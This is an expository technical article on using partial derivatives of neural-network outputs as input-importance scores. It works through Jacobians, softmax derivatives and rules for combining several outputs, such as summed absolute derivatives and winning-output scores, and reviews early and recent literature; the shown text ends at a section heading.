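# Partial derivatives as input-importance scores in neural networks with several outputs

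## What the partial derivatives of a network measure

A neural network is a function that computes a list of output numbers, y_1 to y_K, from a list of input numbers, x_1, x_2 and so on. For example, the inputs might be the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and the outputs one number for each kind of object the photograph might show. Training sets the network's weights, which are the numbers that determine how it computes outputs from inputs. Reading the weights is a poor way to find out which inputs matter, because a large network has millions of them and a weight deep inside it doesn't correspond to any particular input.

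The partial derivative of an output with respect to an input is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Since about 1990, researchers have used the size of this derivative as an importance score, a non-negative number for each input that is meant to express how much the network's output depends on it. They have used these scores to discard useless measurements and, later, to explain individual predictions. The method is simplest for a network with one output, where each input has one derivative. Many networks have several outputs, and classifiers, which assign an example to one of several classes, usually have one for each class.

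### Input derivatives and the Jacobian

The input derivative ∂y_k/∂x_i is the partial derivative of output k with respect to input i at a given data point. *NeuralSens* (Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz, 2022), a paper on software that computes these derivatives, calls this quantity the sensitivity of the output to the input. The Jacobian is the table of all input derivatives at a data point, with one row per output and one column per input.

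A network small enough to work by hand has two inputs, two hidden units and three outputs. Each hidden unit forms a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it through an activation function, here one that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

h_1 = max(0, x_1 + x_2)

h_2 = max(0, x_1 − x_2)

y_1 = 2h_1 + h_2

y_2 = h_1 + 2h_2

y_3 = h_1 + h_2

At the data point x_1 = 1, x_2 = 0.5, the hidden units take the values 1.5 and 0.5, and the outputs are 3.5, 2.5 and 2. To find ∂y_1/∂x_2, follow every route from x_2 to y_1 and multiply the rates along it. The route through h_1 has weight 1, then activation slope 1 (the sum is positive), then weight 2, which makes 2. The route through h_2 has weight −1, slope 1 and weight 1, which makes −1. The chain rule adds the routes, so the derivative is 1. Raising x_2 from 0.5 to 0.6 does lift y_1 from 3.5 to 3.6. The same procedure fills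 in the whole Jacobian:

| | x_1 | x_2 |
|---|---|---|
| y_1 | 3 | 1 |
| y_2 | 3 | −1 |
| y_3 | 2 | 0 |

These numbers hold only near that data point. At x_1 = 0.5, x_2 = 1, the sum inside h_2 is negative, so the unit's slope is zero and the paths through it contribute nothing to the derivatives. Both columns of the Jacobian are then 2, 1, 1.

A deep network has too many routes to follow one by one, because their number multiplies with every layer. Back-propagation avoids following them individually by starting at one output and working back towards the inputs, keeping for each unit only the derivative of that output with respect to the unit. For y_1, the derivatives at the hidden units are 2 and 1. After multiplication by the slopes, the derivative is 2·1 + 1·1 = 3 for x_1 and 2·1 + 1·(−1) = 1 for x_2. One backward pass gives the full first row of the Jacobian, however many inputs the network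 has.

The pass for y_2 has to start from the beginning, since the hidden units now receive 1 and 2. The full Jacobian therefore takes K passes for K outputs. A single pass from all three outputs at once can't replace them, because it gives only the signed column sums. In that pass the hidden units receive 4 and 4, and the inputs receive 8 and 0. The 0 arises because the 1 and −1 for x_2 cancel, and the individual derivatives can't be recovered from the sums.

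The table can also be built one column at a time. Hechtlinger (2016), in *Interpretation of Prediction Models Using the Input Gradient*, describes estimating a derivative numerically by adding a small amount h to one input, running the network forwards, and dividing the change in the output by h. Changing one input this way measures the response of every output to it, so the amount of computation grows with the number of inputs, which for images is far larger than the number of classes.

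The K passes are a practical constraint. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) studied a network that forecasts the three variables of the Lorenz-63 system, a standard set of equations for chaotic motion. With only three outputs, they could differentiate each one separately and add the absolute values. They note that this takes a lot of computation for large weather models, and that many studies first reduce the outputs to one number, such as a regional average, and differentiate that. When they compared separate and combined scores, they found finer structure that the reduction could miss.

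### Why a derivative can rank inputs

In a linear model, the partial derivatives are the coefficients, which statisticians have long read as the effects of the variables. If y = 4x_1 − 0.5x_2, a unit increase in x_1 raises y by 4 and a unit increase in x_2 lowers it by 0.5, whatever their starting values. Hechtlinger argues that the derivative is the natural extension of the coefficient to models whose parameters don't each correspond to a single input.

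Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, take the same step for image classifiers. Near a given data point, a smooth function is close to a linear one, and the coefficients of that linear function are the input derivatives. If d_i is a small change in input i, then

change in y_k ≈ Σ_i (∂y_k/∂x_i) d_i.

A small change to an input with a large derivative changes the output a lot. The approximation may be inaccurate for large changes, and deleting an input is often a large change. If ∂y_k/∂x_i is zero at every possible data point, input i has no effect on output k. A zero at one data point doesn't rule out an effect at others. In the worked network, for example, ∂y_3/∂x_2 is 0 at the first data point and 1 at the second.

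The derivative also describes the trained network, which may differ from the process it was trained to model. Pizarroso and colleagues hold that any network that predicts precisely enough will have the same derivatives, whatever its structure or training, but evidence from Higgs and colleagues counts against relying on this. They compared their network's derivatives with the true ones, which they could calculate from the known Lorenz equations. The network reached an R² of 0.9999 on held-out data (1 would be perfect), yet its derivatives could be furthest from the true ones in the regions where its forecasts were best. This can happen because two curves can lie close together and still have different slopes. A high importance score therefore supports a claim about the model, and further evidence is needed to extend that claim to the world.

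A more elementary problem is that the derivatives depend on the units of the inputs. Suppose both inputs of the small network are lengths in metres. The derivatives of y_1 with respect to x_1 and x_2 are 3 and 1. If we record x_1 in centimetres instead and adjust the weights so that the network computes the same outputs, the derivative for x_1 falls to 0.03, because a one-unit change in x_1 is now a hundredth as large. x_1 then ranks below x_2, although the network behaves as before.

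The usual remedy is to standardise the inputs before training by subtracting each input's mean m and dividing by its standard deviation s. The derivative with respect to the standardised input (x − m)/s equals s times the derivative with respect to x. A change of units multiplies s and divides the derivative by the same number, so their product stays the same. *Feature and Model Selection in Feedforward Neural Networks* (Steppe, 1994) lists this among the typical treatments, along with rescaling every input to a common range such as −1 to 1. For inputs left in their original units, *Variable selection with false discovery rate control in deep neural networks* (Song and Li, 2019) recommends multiplying a score built from absolute derivatives by the standard deviation, and one built from squared derivatives by the variance. Either remedy slightly changes the meaning of the score, which now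 measures the response to a typical variation of the input in a particular dataset. An input that hardly varies in that dataset will score low even if its derivative is large.

### One data point or a whole dataset

The derivatives so far are each taken at a single data point, but deciding which inputs to drop from a model requires a score for the whole dataset. Averaging the derivatives over data points can hide an input's effect, because positive and negative values cancel. In the small network, ∂y_2/∂x_2 is −1 at the first data point and +1 at the second. The average is zero, the same as for an input with no connection to the output, yet at both points a small change in x_2 produces a change of equal size in y_2.

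The same pattern occurs in real data. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) examines a classifier that separates the flower *Iris versicolor* from two related species. *Iris setosa* has smaller petals than versicolor, and *Iris virginica* has larger ones. Enlarging the petals therefore makes a setosa flower more like versicolor and a virginica flower less like it, so the slopes for the two species have opposite signs and offset each other in a signed average.

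Researchers prevent this cancellation by taking absolute values or squares before averaging. For the two points above, the mean absolute derivative and the mean squared derivative are both 1. *Splines-Based Feature Importance in Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025), for example, uses a score that averages absolute derivatives over held-out data. Kolmogorov-Arnold networks learn a curve on each connection instead of a weight.

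Averaging absolute derivatives and averaging squared derivatives can rank inputs differently. If one input has a slope of 1 at every data point and another has a slope of 4 at a fifth of the points and 0 elsewhere, their mean absolute derivatives are 1 and 0.8, but their mean squared derivatives are 1 and 3.2. Squaring favours an input that has a large effect on a few examples. Song and Li applied both versions to derivatives of the training loss and report no significant difference in their results, so the choice may matter less on ordinary data than this example suggests.

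The signed average is still useful when an input's derivative keeps the same sign across examples, because there is little to cancel. Hechtlinger trained a network to classify film reviews as positive or negative from the words they contained, and averaged each word's derivative over 25,000 test reviews. "Excellent" averaged 0.096 and "worst" −0.160. A linear classifier that used only these averages as its coefficients agreed with the network on 24,907 of the reviews, because the network had learned something close to a linear function. Pizarroso and colleagues report the mean, standard deviation and root mean square of each derivative together, so a reader can tell whether its values keep their sign or cancel. A mean near zero with a large standard deviation points to values of opposite sign.

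An average cannot replace the scores at individual points when those scores differ. Baehrens and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that decides whether a point in the plane lies inside a triangle. Both coordinates are equally important over the whole dataset, but along two of the triangle's edges the classification depends almost entirely on one coordinate.

### Logits and the softmax

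For a classifier there is a further choice, because the network computes two sets of numbers that could serve as its outputs. It first gives each class k an unbounded score z_k, the logit. The softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ_l e^(z_l).

The exponentials make every probability positive, and dividing by their sum makes the probabilities sum to one. Adding the same amount to all logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the extra factor cancels in the division. The probabilities therefore depend only on the differences between logits, and z_k − z_l is the logarithm of the ratio p_k/p_l.

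To see how an input moves a probability, take logarithms, which gives ln p_k = z_k − ln Σ_l e^(z_l), and differentiate both sides with respect to x_i. The left side becomes (∂p_k/∂x_i)/p_k. In the last term each logit's derivative acquires the factor e^(z_l)/Σ_m e^(z_m), which is p_l. Multiplying through by p_k gives

∂p_k/∂x_i = p_k (∂z_k/∂x_i − Σ_l p_l ∂z_l/∂x_i).

*Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) derives the same result by differentiating the softmax directly. The sum is the average rate of change of the logits, weighted by each class's probability. The bracket is the rate for class k's logit minus that average, so the class's probability rises only if its logit's rate exceeds the average. The factor p_k scales this difference, so the probability of an improbable class changes little in absolute terms. When one class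 has nearly all the probability, the derivatives of all the class probabilities are close to zero, which is called saturation.

Let the three outputs of the small network be logits. At the first data point the numbers are:

| Class | Logit z | Probability p | ∂z/∂x_1 | ∂z/∂x_2 | ∂p/∂x_1 | ∂p/∂x_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 0.629 | 3 | 1 | 0.088 | 0.379 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.231 | 3 | −1 | 0.032 | −0.323 |
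| 3 | 2.0 | 0.140 | 2 | 0 | −0.121 | −0.056 |

Increasing x_1 raises all three logits steeply, but at similar rates. The logit of class 1 rises only 0.14 faster than the weighted average rate of 2.86, so the derivative of that class's probability with respect to x_1 is 0.629 × 0.14 = 0.088. Input x_2 has smaller effects on the logits, but it moves those of classes 1 and 2 apart. It doesn't change the logit of class 3, but it lowers that class's probability because the weighted average rises at a rate of 0.397. Input x_1 is three times as important as x_2 for the logit of class 1, but x_2 is four times as important as x_1 for that class's probability.

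### From feature selection to saliency maps

Early work aimed to reduce the number of inputs, to make measurement cheaper and computation faster. In *Optimal Input Selection of Neural Networks by Sensitivity Analysis*, Takenaga, Abe and colleagues (1990) gave the derivative of each output with respect to each input for a network at Hitachi that recognised the ten digits from 12 measurements. To test an input for a given digit, they varied it across its range while holding the other inputs at values typical of that digit. They called the input useful for that digit if the curve of the correct output crossed that of the closest competing output. They considered removing inputs that were redundant for almost every digit, and found that they could reduce the 12 inputs to eight with no loss of accuracy.

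Within a few years, researchers developed several ways of turning derivatives into scores, which Steppe reviews. Dennis Ruck added up absolute derivatives over all outputs. To find what affected the efficiency of a nuclear power plant, Guo and Uhrig averaged absolute derivatives over the data for one output at a time. Klimasauskas estimated the derivatives by slightly raising and lowering each input, and plotted them across the input space.

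The phrase "saliency map" first had a different meaning in this literature. In *Visualization of Neural Networks Using Saliency Maps*, Mørch, Kjems and colleagues (1995) used it for pictures of the brain regions that a network trained on brain scans relied on. They scored each point of the scan by how much removing it changed the network's training error. Baehrens and colleagues later used the derivatives of a class probability to explain individual predictions rather than scoring inputs across a whole dataset.

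Simonyan and colleagues applied derivatives to large image networks and popularized the saliency map in its present sense. For a chosen class among the network's 1,000, they ran one backward pass from its logit and arranged the absolute derivatives as an image. Each colour pixel has one input per channel, and they kept the largest absolute derivative among these. They needed no rule for combining outputs because each map concerned a single class. Mapping every class would have taken 1,000 passes and produced 1,000 rankings of the same pixels.

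Choosing one class is reasonable for explaining why a network recognised a dog, but it does not help someone decide which measurements the whole classifier can do without. In a network with several outputs, each input has K derivatives, one for each output, but ranking the inputs requires a single score for each input. Song and Li considered this problem and found it unclear how to define that score.

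## Adding the absolute derivatives of all outputs

In 1990 Dennis Ruck, Steven Rogers and Matthew Kabrisky proposed the oldest rule for turning an input's K derivatives into one score. They took the absolute value of each derivative and added the results over all outputs:

S_i = Σ_k |∂y_k/∂x_i|.

At the first data point in the small worked network, adding the absolute derivatives of all outputs gives S_1 = 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 for x_1 and S_2 = 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 for x_2. An input's score for a whole dataset was calculated by accumulating S_i over many data points.

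The argument for the rule is that an input matters if changing it changes any output. S_i is zero only if all K derivatives are zero, so an input that only one output depends on is still counted. The absolute values stop a rise in one output from cancelling a fall in another. If input i alone changes by a small amount d, the absolute changes in the outputs add up to about S_i·|d|. In the small network, raising x_2 by 0.1 raises y_1 by 0.1, lowers y_2 by 0.1 and leaves y_3 unchanged, so the total absolute change is 0.2.

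Zurada (1994) started from a similar idea in *Neural Networks Modeling for Yield Enhancement in Semiconductor Manufacturing*. In a paper with Aleksander Malinowski and Ian Cloete, Zurada looked for superfluous inputs by analysing "the total disturbance of network outputs due to perturbed inputs".

The classifiers in this early work differ from modern ones in a way that affects the whole dispute about the sum. Each output passed through its own sigmoid, the function 1/(1 + e^(−a)), which squeezes any number a into the range from 0 to 1. Reinhart (1994), in *A FORTRAN Based Learning System Using Multilayer Back-Propagation Neural Network Techniques*, writes out the derivative for such a network with one hidden layer:

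∂y_k/∂x_i = y_k(1 − y_k) Σ_m w_mk h_m(1 − h_m) v_im,

where h_m is the value of hidden unit m, v_im the weight from input i to that unit, and w_mk the weight from the unit to output k. No other output appears in the formula, so nothing forces the outputs to sum to one, and an input can raise all of them at once. Steppe, whose dissertation contains the fullest study of the score, also used sigmoid outputs throughout. The main objection to the sum, that softmax probabilities can only rise at each other's expense, therefore doesn't apply directly to these experiments. Saturation does, because the factor y_k(1 − y_k) falls from 0.25 when the output is 0.5 to about 0.01 when it is 0.99.

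### Where to take the derivatives

Ruck wanted the score to reflect the network's behaviour over the whole input space. Covering that space with a grid of R values for each of M inputs would mean evaluating the derivatives at R^M points, which is ten billion for ten inputs with ten values each.

Steppe treated the ideal version of this calculation as the true score, calling it the "truth model", and judged practical scores as approximations to it. The integrated score is the average of S_i over the box that the observed ranges of the inputs define:

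(1/V) ∫ S_i(x) dx,

where V is the volume of the box.

Ruck's method, the first approximation, takes each training example and moves one input through R evenly spaced values across its range while the others stay fixed, then does the same with the next input. These artificial examples are the pseudo-data. A second approximation draws points at random from the box, and a third averages S_i over the training examples. The table gives the number of points each needs for 300 training examples, ten inputs and ten values per input.

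| Version | Where it takes derivatives | Number of points |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated | A full grid over the box | 10,000,000,000 |
| Pseudo-data | Training examples with one input moved | 30,000 |
| Random data | Uniform draws from the box | Chosen by the user |
| Known data | The training examples | 300 |

Steppe compared the versions on three artificial problems, each with two classes, one useful input and one noise input. The classes were far apart in one problem, overlapped slightly in another and overlapped heavily in the third. For each version, she divided the useful input's score by the noise input's score. In networks with one hidden unit, this ratio, averaged over 30 training runs, was about 9 for all four versions when the classes were far apart, and between 14 and 18 in the other two problems.

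That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. With a single hidden unit, the formula for the derivative reduces to a product in which only the weight v_i differs between inputs. The ratio of two inputs' derivatives is then the same at every point, so the choice of points can't affect it within any one such network. The integrated and known-data ratios also stayed close in networks with several hidden units, which is stronger evidence because the ratio can vary between points there.

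The integrated score may also not be the right standard, because it gives equal weight to every combination of inputs in the box, including combinations that never occur. When the classes were far apart, the network's outputs were steepest in the empty gap between them. Steppe notes that the network approximated the true class probabilities poorly there, since it had no examples to learn from. The integrated score gives this gap full weight, while the known-data score gives it almost none. She recommended the known-data score, which needs the fewest calculations and is computed only where there are data.

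How the network was trained affected the scores more than the choice of points did. When Steppe gave a network more hidden units than it needed and trained it for a long time, the extra units began to fit the noise input, and that input's score rose relative to the useful input's. This can happen without changing the network's error rate, so an accurate network can still give misleading scores.

Noise inputs also score well above zero, even in well-trained networks, and by an amount that varies from problem to problem. A user therefore can't identify inputs to discard by looking for scores of zero. Steppe instead added an artificial noise input to the data, trained the network many times from different starting weights, and kept only inputs whose average score was significantly higher than the noise input's. Because this requires one statistical test per input, she divided the permitted error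 rate among the tests. With ten inputs and an overall rate of 5%, each test uses a threshold of 0.5%.

### Scores based on the probability of error

A classifier's user may care more about whether the answer is wrong than about how much the outputs change. If the outputs approximate the class probabilities, the probability of error when choosing class k is 1 − y_k. Priddy, whose work Steppe reviews, proposed adding the absolute derivatives of these error probabilities over all classes.

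This is Ruck's score again, because the derivative of 1 − y_k is the derivative of y_k with its sign reversed, and the absolute value removes the sign. Priddy missed this equality by writing the error probability of class k as the sum of all the other outputs, and derived only an upper bound of K − 1 times Ruck's score. The two expressions for the error are the same if the outputs sum to one, but the outputs of separate sigmoids do so only approximately.

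Steppe objected that a classifier doesn't choose every class. It chooses the one with the largest output, so its probability of error is 1 minus that output, and the natural score is

G_i = |∂y_max/∂x_i|,

averaged over the data, where y_max is the largest output at each data point. This winning-output score needs one backward pass per data point instead of K. *Feature Saliency Measures*, an article on the same group of scores, also presents it as a more efficient measure.

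If the outputs sum to one, G_i is at most half of S_i. The derivatives then sum to zero, so the derivative of the winning output equals minus the sum of the others, and its absolute value can't exceed the sum of theirs. With two classes, G_i is exactly half of S_i, so the two scores always rank inputs identically. With more classes, G_i reaches half of S_i only when all the losing outputs move in the same direction.

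The summed score and the winning-output score can then disagree considerably. Suppose that class 1 is winning, and that the derivatives of the three outputs are 0.3, −0.2 and −0.1 for one input and 0.1, 0.2 and −0.3 for another. The summed score is 0.6 for both inputs, but the winning-output score is 0.3 for the first and 0.1 for the second. A third input with derivatives 0, 0.2 and −0.2 has a summed score of 0.4 but a winning-output score of zero. A small change in this input shifts probability between the two losing classes without changing the chance of error. The input can therefore be ignored if only the final decision counts, but not if a doctor is going to read the second and third most likely diagnoses.

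### Steppe's comparisons

Steppe tested the relation between the two scores on two artificial problems. One was the exclusive-or (XOR) problem, in which two classes occupy opposite quarters of a square, so that neither input is any use without the other. Of 51 networks trained on it, she kept the 30 that got at least 93% of their training examples right. The other problem had four classes, each a round cloud of points in the plane, and all 30 networks trained on it met her standard of 95%. These are the average scores:

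| Problem | Input | Half the summed score | Winning-output score |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR, two classes | x | 1.001 | 1.001 |
| | y | 1.078 | 1.078 |
| Four classes | x | 0.879 | 0.843 |
| | y | 0.567 | 0.606 |

The XOR results match the theory to three decimals, evidently because training made the two sigmoid outputs sum to nearly one, although the network's design didn't require it. The four-class results do not match. Steppe concluded that with more than two classes, the winning-output score is generally below its limit of half the summed score, but her score for y is above it. The limit applies to outputs that always sum to one, and the four sigmoid outputs did not.

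Her test on real data used forward-looking infrared (FLIR) images. The task was to tell tanks, trucks and armoured personnel carriers from objects that were not targets, using nine measurements of each object, such as its length-to-width ratio, maximum brightness and contrast with the background. She trained 30 networks, each on a different random 300 of the 550 examples. They misclassified 3.3% of their training examples and 9.4% of a separate test set.

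The pseudo-data, random-data and known-data versions of the summed score gave almost the same results, with the highest-ranked measurement scoring 4.54, 4.56 and 4.53 times as much as the lowest. Scores based only on the size of the weights leaving each input produced similar rankings but smaller ratios, between 3.2 and 3.5. Two scores that used the network's error on the training examples ranked the measurements quite differently. The highest-ranked measurement scored about ten times as much as the lowest under one of them, and about 60 times as much under the other. The summed derivatives gave the same two measurements nearly equal scores and ranked them in the opposite order.

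Steppe then removed the measurements one at a time, starting with the lowest-ranked, and trained new networks on the rest. With any of the scores, she could remove one to three measurements with little or no loss of accuracy. After that, accuracy varied greatly with the score she had used. She thought this was because she had calculated the scores only once, with all nine measurements present, and scoring the remaining ones again would have changed many of their ranks.

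These results give little evidence on whether adding is the right way to combine outputs. The FLIR and XOR problems had two classes. When two outputs mirror each other, an input's derivatives are d and −d, so their absolute values add up to 2|d|, the maximum absolute value is |d|, and their squares add up to 2d². All three rules rank the inputs in the same order at any data point. Only the four-class problem could have separated the summed score from the winning-output score, and both scores ranked x above y there. Steppe preferred the winning-output score for classifiers, because it is linked to the error rate and takes less computation, and the known-data sum for networks that predict quantities.

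### The largest derivative and the sum of squares

Two other rules also consider every output but weight them differently. One scores an input by its largest absolute derivative across the outputs. The other sums the input's squared derivatives and usually takes the square root to restore the original scale. In the small network, the first rule gives scores of 3 for x_1 and 1 for x_2, and the second, with the square root, gives 4.7 and 1.4.

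All three rules agree there, but they can rank inputs differently when one input affects many outputs slightly and another affects a single output strongly. Suppose input A has a derivative of 1 for each of ten outputs, and input B has a derivative of 4 for one output and 0 for the other nine. The sum ranks A first, by 10 to 4. The largest derivative ranks B first, by 4 to 1, and so does the root sum of squares, by 4 to 3.2. The choice of rule depends on whether ten small disturbances are worse than one large one, which can't be determined from the derivatives.

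With K outputs, if one input's sum of absolute derivatives is more than K times another's, its largest absolute derivative must also be greater. This is because the largest is at least the sum divided by K and at most the sum. In the small network, which has three outputs, the sums are 8 and 2, so the two rules had to agree. In a classifier with 1,000 classes, the rules can disagree over a much wider range of ratios between the sums.

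When we score an input over a whole dataset, the sum has a practical advantage over the maximum, because we get the same result whether we first add over outputs or average over data points. The order does matter for the maximum. Suppose a network has two outputs, and an input's derivative is 2 for output 1 and 0 for output 2 on half of the data, and the reverse on the other half. Taking the maximum at each data point and then averaging gives 2. Averaging each output's absolute derivatives first gives 1 for both outputs, so the maximum is 1. A report that uses the maximum therefore needs to state which step came first.

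For a network with several outputs, the NeuralSens software of Pizarroso and colleagues reports a mean, standard deviation and root mean square for each output, then combines each statistic across the outputs. The combined mean averages signed numbers, so outputs can cancel, as they do for x_2 at the first data point of the small network, where it is zero. Outputs can't cancel in the combined root mean square. At a single data point, it equals the sum of the absolute derivatives divided by the number of outputs, so it ranks inputs exactly as Ruck's score does. At the first data point, it is 0.67 for x_2 and 2.67 for x_1.

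The combined standard deviation measures how much the derivatives differ from one another. It is 0.82 for x_2 and 0.47 for x_1, because x_1 changes all three outputs in the same direction at similar rates. For package users who want a measure of importance, the root mean square is the appropriate statistic.

### Regression and the Lorenz-63 system

The sum is most natural in regression, where the outputs are quantities such as temperatures or currents. No constraint links these outputs, so a change in one is separate information and does not imply an opposite change in another.

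The network that Higgs and colleagues trained on the Lorenz-63 system is a clear case. The system describes a state with three variables:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

The state traces a butterfly-shaped path, circling within one lobe and then crossing to the other at irregular intervals. The network had three hidden layers and learned from a simulated path of 200,000 steps. It took the three variables at one moment and predicted their values 0.25 time units later, so its Jacobian had three rows and three columns.

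Higgs and colleagues calculated the summed absolute derivatives at points along a separate simulated path. The scores were low on the lobes and highest in the region between them, where x and y are close to zero and a small change can send the state to either side. In that region y was the most important input, followed by x, while z mattered little. This is plausible because z affects x and y only through the product xz in the second equation, so when x is near zero a change in z hardly affects either of them at first. In this example the sum works as its proponents intend, since one plot per input shows where the forecast as a whole is most sensitive to that input.

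The sum doesn't show which output responds to the input. A sum of 8 could come from absolute derivatives of 3, 3 and 2 or from 8, 0 and 0. Higgs and colleagues had this problem when they summed SHAP scores in the same way. SHAP scores an input by how much the prediction changes when the input's actual value replaces a reference value, averaged over all combinations of the other inputs. Input y had the highest summed score, but the separate scores showed that this came largely from its effect on the predicted z. This matters to someone who only wants to forecast x.

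Taking absolute values also removes the direction of each effect. Higgs and colleagues compared the derivatives with scores from methods that multiply each derivative by the value of the input, or do something similar. With the signs kept, the two groups of scores were almost uncorrelated (−0.08 to 0.02). With the signs removed, the correlation rose to as much as 0.35. Methods that disagree about direction can therefore look moderately consistent when only sizes are compared. For a network with three outputs, this is easy to remedy by publishing the nine separate scores beside the three sums, as Higgs and colleagues did in an appendix.

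Large weather models have too many outputs to add the absolute derivatives of all of them, so the shortcut is to differentiate a regional average or another combined number. This gives the right quantity if the combined number is what matters, but it is an unsafe substitute for the summed absolute derivatives because opposite effects cancel, as they did for x_2 in the single pass from all three outputs. For example, if an input warms the west of a region by one degree and cools an equally large east by one degree, the derivative of the regional average with respect to that input is zero. Higgs and colleagues describe the shortcut as relying on the assumption that the combined number represents the phenomenon of interest.

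Averaging over random signs avoids the cancellation, but it gives the sum of the squared derivatives instead of the sum of their absolute values. The method multiplies each output by +1 or −1 at random, adds the results, runs one backward pass and squares the resulting derivative. For x_2 in the small network, the derivatives 1 and −1 cancel for half of the sign choices and reinforce each other for the rest, so the square is 0 or 4 with equal probability. Its average is 2, which equals 1² + (−1)² + 0². The same holds for any number of outputs, because the products of different derivatives are positive as often as negative and average to zero. A few dozen passes can therefore give a usable but noisy estimate for a network with thousands of outputs.

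### Output units and duplicated outputs

When regression outputs have different units, so do their derivatives, and the sum depends on which units we choose. Zurada describes a network with eleven inputs and thirteen outputs for a stage in the manufacture of transistors. The outputs include currents, resistances and voltages, so the sum of their derivatives has no meaning until someone decides how many amperes and how many ohms to treat as equivalent to one volt.

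Consider a network that predicts temperature in degrees Celsius and air pressure in hectopascals from two standardised inputs, A and B. Its derivatives at some data point are:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature (°C) | 2 | 1 |
| Pressure (hPa) | 1 | 2.5 |

The summed score is 3 for A and 3.5 for B, so B ranks first. If the pressure is expressed in kilopascals, each of which is ten hectopascals, its derivatives fall to 0.1 for A and 0.25 for B, and the sums become 2.1 and 1.25. A now ranks first, although the network makes the same predictions. Standardising the inputs doesn't prevent this, because the problem comes from the scale of the outputs. The largest derivative and the sum of squares have the same weakness.

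The ranking of two inputs is unaffected by the choice of output units only when one input has the larger absolute derivative for every output. This is true of x_1 in the small network, where its absolute derivatives are 3, 3 and 2 and those of x_2 are 1, 1 and 0, so no change of output units could put x_2 ahead. The condition is easy to check from the Jacobian.

Otherwise the usual remedy is to divide each output's derivatives by that output's standard deviation over the data. If the temperature has a standard deviation of 5 °C and the pressure one of 5 hPa, A scores 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 and B scores 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. If the pressure is given in kilopascals, its standard deviation is 0.5 and the scores are unchanged. The division treats typical variations in all outputs as equally important. This can be a poor judgement, because an output that hardly varies, or varies only through measurement error,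 gets the same weight as one that people's safety depends on. Where the outputs have known costs, it is better to weight them by cost and publish the weights.

Duplicated outputs distort the summed scores even after standardisation. Suppose that the network predicts the temperature twice, for two thermometers side by side. The second prediction adds no information about the weather, but the standardised scores become 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.0 for A and 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.9 for B, so A now ranks above B. Exact copies are rare, but near copies are common, for example when a weather model predicts temperature on a fine grid and pressure on a coarse one. The inputs that drive temperature will then get high scores simply because the model has more temperature outputs.

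Duplicating an output doesn't change the largest derivative, so A stays at 0.4 and B at 0.5. The simplest way to correct the sum is to split one output's weight among a group of related outputs, so that each thermometer counts for half. This restores the sums of 0.6 and 0.7, but someone has to decide which outputs belong together.

A more systematic remedy uses the covariance matrix C of the outputs, which records how each pair of outputs varies together over the data. If a is the column of derivatives for an input, the score is the square root of aᵀC⁻¹a. When the outputs are uncorrelated, this is the root sum of squares of the standardised derivatives. If temperature and pressure are uncorrelated, the score is √0.20 ≈ 0.45 for A and √0.29 ≈ 0.54 for B. Changing the units does not affect the score, because the changes to a and C cancel. Adding a second thermometer does not affect it either,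 provided that we use the pseudo-inverse of C, since C has no inverse when two outputs are identical. However, the score magnifies any movement that is unusual in the data. If two outputs nearly always rise and fall together, an input that drives them slightly apart will receive a very high score, even if the difference between them is unimportant.

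## What happens to the sum when the outputs are softmax probabilities

Softmax probabilities must sum to one, so none of them can change alone. The algebra shows that this constraint does little harm to the sum of absolute derivatives. Song and Li wrote that adding absolute derivatives "seems problematic" for softmax outputs, which is plausible given the constraint, but they gave no derivation and turned to their own score, which differentiates the training loss. The sum has two weaknesses in classifiers that are more serious, but the constraint does not cause them.

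### Why the signed derivatives cancel

At every data point, p_1 + … + p_K = 1. The right side is constant, so differentiating both sides with respect to input i gives

Σ_k ∂p_k/∂x_i = 0.

In any softmax classifier, the derivatives of the output probabilities with respect to any one input sum to zero. In the small worked network, the derivatives are 0.379, −0.323 and −0.056 for x_2, and 0.088, 0.032 and −0.121 for x_1. Both sets sum to zero, apart from a rounding error of 0.001 for x_1.

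*ECSEL* (2026), a paper on classifiers built from explicit equations, describes this as competition between classes, in which raising one probability necessarily lowers others. At least one other class must lose probability, but some may gain. In the small network, raising x_1 makes classes 1 and 2 more probable and class 3 less probable.

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of limits on how strongly networks respond to small changes, gives the matrix of derivatives of the probabilities with respect to the logits as diag(p) − ppᵀ. The derivative of p_k is p_k(1 − p_k) with respect to its own logit and −p_k p_l with respect to the logit of another class l. Each column sums to zero because raising one logit only moves probability between classes. The matrix is symmetric, so each row also sums to zero, and equal changes to all logits therefore leave the probabilities unchanged.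 Lerma and Lucas point out that if an input raises all logits at the same rate, its probability derivatives are all zero, however large its logit derivatives are.

The sum need not be zero when each output has its own sigmoid. With 1,000 sigmoid outputs, all at 0.5, where a sigmoid's slope is 0.25, an input that raises every logit at a rate of 1 has a summed score of 1,000 × 0.25 = 250. In a softmax classifier with 1,000 logits, an input that raises them all at that rate scores zero.

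The sum of signed derivatives is therefore useless as an importance score for a softmax classifier. A single backward pass from all the probabilities gives zero for every input, whatever the network has learned. The NeuralSens software of Pizarroso and colleagues accepts softmax outputs, but its combined mean is always zero for them for the same reason.

The zero mean makes the package's combined standard deviation more useful than it is for other networks. Its formula adds each output's variance to the squared distance between that output's mean and the combined mean. When the combined mean is zero, the result is the root mean square of the input's derivatives across all outputs and data points (if the standard deviation divides by the number of data points). It therefore measures the size of the derivatives, as an importance score should.

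The identity also means that each of the K derivatives is minus the sum of the others, so K − 1 backward passes are enough to fill in the Jacobian. For this reason, the smmargins software guide *How to compute marginal effects for multinomial and ordered outcome models* warns users not to treat the K average effects as independent. Counting the probabilities that respond to an input is not very informative either, because in a classifier with 1,000 classes, an input that changes a single logit changes all 1,000 probabilities.

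### Counting each shift of probability twice

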